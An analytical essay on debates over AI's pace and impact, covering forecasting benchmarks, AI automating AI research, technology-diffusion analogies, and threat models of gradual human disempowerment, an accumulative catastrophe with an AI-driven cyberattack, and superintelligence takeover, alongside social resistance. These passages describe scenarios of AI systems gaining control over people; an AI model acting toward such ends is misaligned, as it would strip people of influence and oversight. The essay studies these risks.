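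The two groups jointly predicted that AI might match or beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail unpredictably at chores such as booking a flight. They also expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently. The benchmark prediction has been accurate so far. The prediction about science has fared badly, because by November 2026 AI was much closer to independent discovery than the groups' statement had suggested, even though Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis and mathematics may not count as science.

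### Can AI out-forecast people?

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought people were already close to the "irreducible error", the uncertainty that remains however well someone reasons.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a party has a 70 per cent chance of winning, given everything anyone could know. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the party wins and 0.49 if it loses. That averages 0.21, and no forecaster, however intelligent, can do better. A forecaster who says 60 per cent does only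 slightly worse, averaging 0.22.

Alexander and his co-authors accept that such limits exist but see no reason to think people have already reached them. Someone writing in 1980 would have placed the limit at the level of professional pundits, but researchers later discovered superforecasters and then better ways to combine their judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never took human ability to be fixed, since people improve with better data and tools, including AI. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because an AI can hardly outperform a human team that may use any AI it likes. The original version avoids this problem only by specifying "simple automated tools".

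In October 2025, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison, gave superforecasters an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model 0.101, where lower is better. These scores are equivalent to always assigning probabilities of about 72 and 68 per cent, respectively, to the outcome that occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not gain a meaningful lead was therefore correct at that date, although many of the questions concerned share prices and other statistics, not geopolitics. On the institute's trend line, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. That would not refute the prediction, but it would bring it close to failing.

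The scenario in *AI 2027* could still happen under either result. It depends first on AI's ability to write code, and a machine could be far better than people at that while predicting elections no better than they do.

### AI's share of AI research

The evidence most relevant to the scenario comes from AI companies' own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks from its researchers that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

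The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Workers in general use far less, and spend only about a twentieth of their hours using AI. Alexander and his co-authors were right that AI companies would adopt AI faster than almost anyone else.

How much this speeds up research is less clear. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work and AI instantly does 46 of them. The project then takes 54 hours, which is 1.85 times as fast. The true gain is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results, and experiments still take time to run. If 25 of the 100 hours always need a person, the project can never go more than four times as fast, however good AI becomes at the other 75.

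In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That claim is harder to defend now that the agents' success rate has doubled in seven months. But agents that help with research are not yet the loop in *AI 2027*, where each generation of AI must shorten the time to the next. Computing power may be one obstacle, since Kaplan thinks it may be the most important resource for AI research, and writing better code does not add chip factories. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a year after Agent-3 appears in the story.

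The history of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. Better electric motors helped manufacturers make many things, but they could not design their own successors, which AI might do. The usual obstacles to adoption are also weakest inside AI companies, where the people who develop the technology use it most.

### Electricity or a new workforce?

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast that AI will take decades to spread on a reference class, general-purpose technologies. David and Wright quote a definition of these as technologies that can be improved a great deal, have many uses across products and processes, and work well with other technologies. Economists have put waterwheels, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system on the list. David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may not have been long enough for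 so many revolutions. A base rate taken from this class depends on which technologies are included.

Even the history of electricity does not clearly imply that AI will take decades to spread. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of factory power about 21 years after the light bulb appeared, while generative AI use reached 5.3 per cent of working hours less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. If the later stages went faster by the same factor, AI would reach 50 per cent around 2030 and 80 per cent around 2032. These dates are unreliable, because an hour spent using AI is not an hour of work done by AI, and because counting from the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 instead would make AI much slower than electricity. But the figure of forty years from the same comparison also depends on where the count starts.

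*AI 2027* implicitly uses a different reference class, since it counts Agent-3 in copies of human coders. Employers do not have to redesign a workplace around the people they hire, because new workers learn how it works and ask when they are unsure. David and Wright's own history includes an example. More than a million Europeans a year came to the United States in the decade before 1914, and industry employed them while most factories still had the old layout. If AI systems could learn a job as those immigrants did, the history of electric motors would be a poor guide to how fast AI would spread. But a new workforce faces other obstacles, such as professional licences, employers' distrust and opposition from existing workers.

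The joint statement partly supports this view. "Humans in the cloud" are a workforce, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed such systems within the next decade, though they add that their framework could remain useful if the systems arrived more gradually. Present systems do not fit neatly into either class. They can take instructions in ordinary language, as a colleague can, but mostly do not learn a workplace's habits by working there.

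*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains that today's economic statistics cannot settle the matter because electricity also produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades. Weak results now are therefore what we would expect even of a technology that later proves transformative. Those who expect rapid diffusion add that a highly capable AI might solve the problems of its own deployment, so data from before it exists would be a poor guide to how fast it would spread. This is a fair point about the evidence, but it also means that no disappointing figure could count against their forecast, much as no breakthrough could count against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

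Other critics object to the word "normal" even if the change is slow. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but says they infer that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. That inference would be weak, since farming spread over thousands of years and still changed how most people lived. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually become able to replace people in most of what they do, as Narayanan's comments seem to imply.

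Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that people found other things to do when machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. But those people moved largely into mental work, and if machines took over most of that too, people would have fewer kinds of work to move into.

The history of electrification therefore makes it less likely that AI of the present kind will transform the whole economy within a few years. It gives much less reason to doubt that a few companies could use AI to build something far more capable, because they can do that before hospitals, courts and factories have changed. To show that this is unlikely, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to establish that an AI cannot learn to do people's work without years of real-world practice. The factories Paul David studied provide no evidence on this, because electric motors do not learn.

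## Gradual disempowerment and the social response to technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and people to stay in control of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that slow change could itself make people lose control, even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no AI system tries to seize power. Companies, governments and individuals would keep handing work and decisions to machines that were better or cheaper, until people had little influence left. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that this forecast leaves out how people have responded to disruptive technology in the past, often by fighting it.

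### How people could lose their influence

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer all three deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second, which they give more weight, is that none of the three has ever been able to work without people. For example, a café sells coffee to customers who have money, and most of them have it because someone needs their labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

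If AI did the work instead, this dependence would end. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and most people would lose their main source of income. In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people might live better than today on benefits or investments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

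An ideology used to need living believers, so one that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. This cultural safeguard would not apply to an ideology that AI systems passed to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and mostly harmless example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

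Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would need much less from them. The nearest precedent is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens than a state funded by their taxes. This is some of the best historical evidence in the paper, because it concerns governments that did become less dependent on their people. There are exceptions, though. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them.

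### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a more violent route. She contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a further shock.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals hack networked fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

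Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment and does not estimate its probability. She responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can become global, but most of the systems it disrupted recovered.

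### Jedlička's missing mechanisms

Jedlička accepts that AI might disempower people but doubts that it would do so smoothly. He says that both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, where a change produces more of the same. In his view, they leave out balancing feedback, where a change provokes something that counteracts it, as a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. He also says that they reduce people to onlookers, and he therefore considers them technologically deterministic. He lists several social mechanisms that could slow, speed up or redirect AI.

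People respond to a technology according to how they interpret it, whether or not they are right. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause. Fisher and Severini noted that belief in AGI can help bring it about, but a forecast can also alarm people into preventing what it predicts. Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope their forecast will have this second effect, since they end by urging people to intervene.

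Beliefs have larger effects when people organise around them. Jedlička's main examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects opposing blocs to form. "AI-loyalists" would depend on the industry for their living, while "anti-AI radicals" would include many who had lost jobs or independence to it. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations.

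Path dependence means that early choices limit later ones. British railway companies built tracks of different widths, or gauges, until Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to establish a single standard. Politics helped decide the gauge in both countries, but railways were spreading anyway. The example is therefore good evidence that society shapes the details of a technology but poor evidence that it can stop one. Details may matter more in AI, however, because they include how a model responds to human instructions. Jedlička suggests that early decisions about training data and rules of behaviour could leave lasting traces in later models.

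Countries also differ in how they can respond. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. American companies face fewer rules. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

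The last mechanisms are psychological. People become attached to whatever responds to them reliably. Jedlička cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. But people also show "reactance", an urge to regain a freedom they feel they are losing, so someone who feels watched or managed by AI may rebel. Jedlička does not say which tendency will be stronger. Attachment could easily help Kulveit and colleagues' forecast come true, since people who love a chatbot have a reason to oppose restrictions on it.

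### The social singularity

Jedlička calls the most extreme reaction a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves that happens because people expect a technological singularity. The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and delays alone don't qualify. It could come years before any superintelligent machine and could prevent anyone from building one.

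This separates two events that forecasters usually treat as one. It also shows a weakness in any scenario where people learn that their world is about to end and carry on as before. But Jedlička does not say how large a reaction would count as a social singularity, so we could probably identify one only afterwards.

He also cautions that his historical analogies are "mainly heuristic", meaning they suggest what to look for without implying that AI will follow the same course. They are a good reason to include resistance in a scenario, but they don't show how often resistance succeeds.

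### Dafoe and the open door

Jedlička borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Allan Dafoe defended a form of technological determinism in a 2015 paper. His answer to this image, from a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, is that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Dafoe accepts that a group can ignore a new technology or use it however it likes. But if another group gains an advantage from the technology, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to its rival, even if nobody wants that result. Social shaping of technology therefore weakens at larger scales. Dafoe thinks that researchers who study particular decisions can be right that people make choices, and that those who study centuries can also be right that few individuals could have changed the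 trends. He also suspects that many claims of path dependence are exaggerated, because the technology that won was often simply more practical. Vinge had used competition to argue that the singularity was inevitable, but Dafoe also explains when competition matters less, such as when a country has no dangerous neighbours.

His main case is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa government gathered gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns, until the country had largely lost the technology. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

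The case supports Dafoe, since Japan's choice lasted only until a stronger power decided to end it. But it lasted two centuries, and Japan maintained it alone, protected by the sea. If every country capable of building advanced AI agreed to stop, there would be no outsider to end the agreement as Perry ended Japan's policy. Dafoe's argument implies that such an agreement would be difficult to reach and keep, because each country would fear that another was cheating, but not that it would be impossible.

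A simple calculation shows how competition can work without coercion and how much rules can affect it. Suppose human-run and AI-run firms each start with half an economy.

| Growth of human-run firms | Growth of AI-run firms | Human-run share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 10% a year | 9% |
| 2% a year | 3% a year | 43% |

In the first row, human-run firms grow by about 80 per cent over the 30 years, but their share of the economy falls from half to less than a tenth, even though nobody forces them to give anything up. In the second, taxes and laws have removed most of the AI-run firms' advantage, and human-run firms keep a large share. But a country with these rules also grows more slowly than a country without them, so its share of the two countries' combined output shrinks, just as the human-run firms' share does in the first row.

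Dafoe led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when he gave the interview, and a company trying to build AGI benefits if people believe nobody can stop it. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but he had made it years before he joined the company.

### What the Luddites' defeat shows

The Luddites lost. In 1812 Parliament made breaking certain textile machines punishable by death, soldiers guarded the mills, and manufacturers went on installing machinery.

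Jedlička can still cite the episode, because anyone who had forecast in 1810 that workers would accept the machines quietly would have been wrong within two years. The outcome also depended on politics. Parliament represented property owners and very few workers. If more workers had been able to vote, as people who oppose AI can today, Parliament might have slowed the spread of the machines or compensated those who lost their living.

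Dafoe can reply that a ban would have protected the weavers only until foreign mills using the same machines could undersell British ones. He allows for fierce resistance but predicts that it will usually fail when the technology gives its users a large advantage. The Luddites' defeat fits that prediction, but one case cannot show how often it holds. Nuclear weapons give their owners an enormous advantage, yet most countries have chosen not to build them.

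The experience of later workers matters more for Kulveit and colleagues' forecast. Mechanised industry still needed millions of people, who could strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed an educated workforce and willing soldiers. British workers therefore gained influence in the decades after the Luddites' defeat. If AI removed the need for human labour, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the people who lost out would have no similar chance to gain influence later.

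### How far the scenarios already answer the objection

Jedlička overstates his case when he says that the two scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes balancing feedback, although it eventually fails. Citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them more closely. She also allows for local recoveries, and refers to a threshold beyond which "negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process".

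Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and stop it, because the companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the money on influencing governments and public opinion. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to shape policy and culture. The state, the economy and culture might keep one another in check, but they argue that a remedy in one can create a weakness in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. This is a serious problem for Jedlička's suggestion that European welfare systems could soften the shock.

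Kulveit and colleagues propose limits such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect most of these to be stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. And if only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. They cite Dafoe's 2015 paper among their sources for this kind of competition.

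Kulveit and colleagues give a weaker answer on revolt. They say that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down, but this assumes that AI already runs much of the police and army. People could resist earlier, while the government still relied on human officers. Kulveit and colleagues do offer a reason people might wait too long. Prosperity could hide their loss of influence, and in one simplified path, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. But the paper never examines who would lose out first, how those people might organise, or what would happen if they won, so Jedlička is right that this part of the account is missing.

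He does not say when each mechanism becomes decisive either, leaving that to future research, and he accepts that some paths full of conflict could still end in disempowerment. His objection therefore removes support for the idea of a smooth decline, but does not show that people are likely to keep their influence.

### Resistance in 2026

Local votes in the United States on 3 November 2026 provided some new evidence for Jedlička's view. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent of voters opposed approving data centres for AI.

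These results contradict any forecast in which the public stays passive, but they hinder AI less than one might expect from the margins. The Joliet vote was only advisory, and Redbud Consulting's tracking site, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), counts advisory questions alongside bans, limits on electricity use and zoning votes. Dafoe's mechanism also operates here on a small scale, because a company that one town rejects can try another, and towns that want the tax revenue have a reason to accept it.

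*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to these concerns and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. People might raise the same complaints about an aluminium smelter. The votes were balancing feedback, but they were mostly not a response to an expected singularity.

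A lawsuit filed on 12 November comes closer to what Jedlička has in mind. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs are thus using the companies' own forecasts to argue for stopping them. A court-ordered halt would be a strong candidate for a social singularity, but filing a suit does not by itself change the course of AI development.

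Opinion polls suggest that such efforts could find wide support. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Miller mentions a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Some may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills, so the poll does not show that half of voters want to halt AI research.

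Meanwhile, investment in AI infrastructure was still adding to American growth in the third quarter, and companies released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Dafoe would expect this, but a month is too short to show that the opposition has failed. Data centres take years to plan and build, so even effective local bans would not yet have affected the models on sale.

A better test will be whether the restrictions reduce how much computing power companies can build in total or only move construction to other towns, states and countries. A move would support Dafoe's view, while a reduction, or similar limits that national governments adopt and keep, would support Jedlička's. Neither result would settle the later part of Kulveit and colleagues' forecast, which concerns what people could do once employers no longer needed their work and governments no longer needed their taxes. The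 people who voted in November 2026 were still needed for both.
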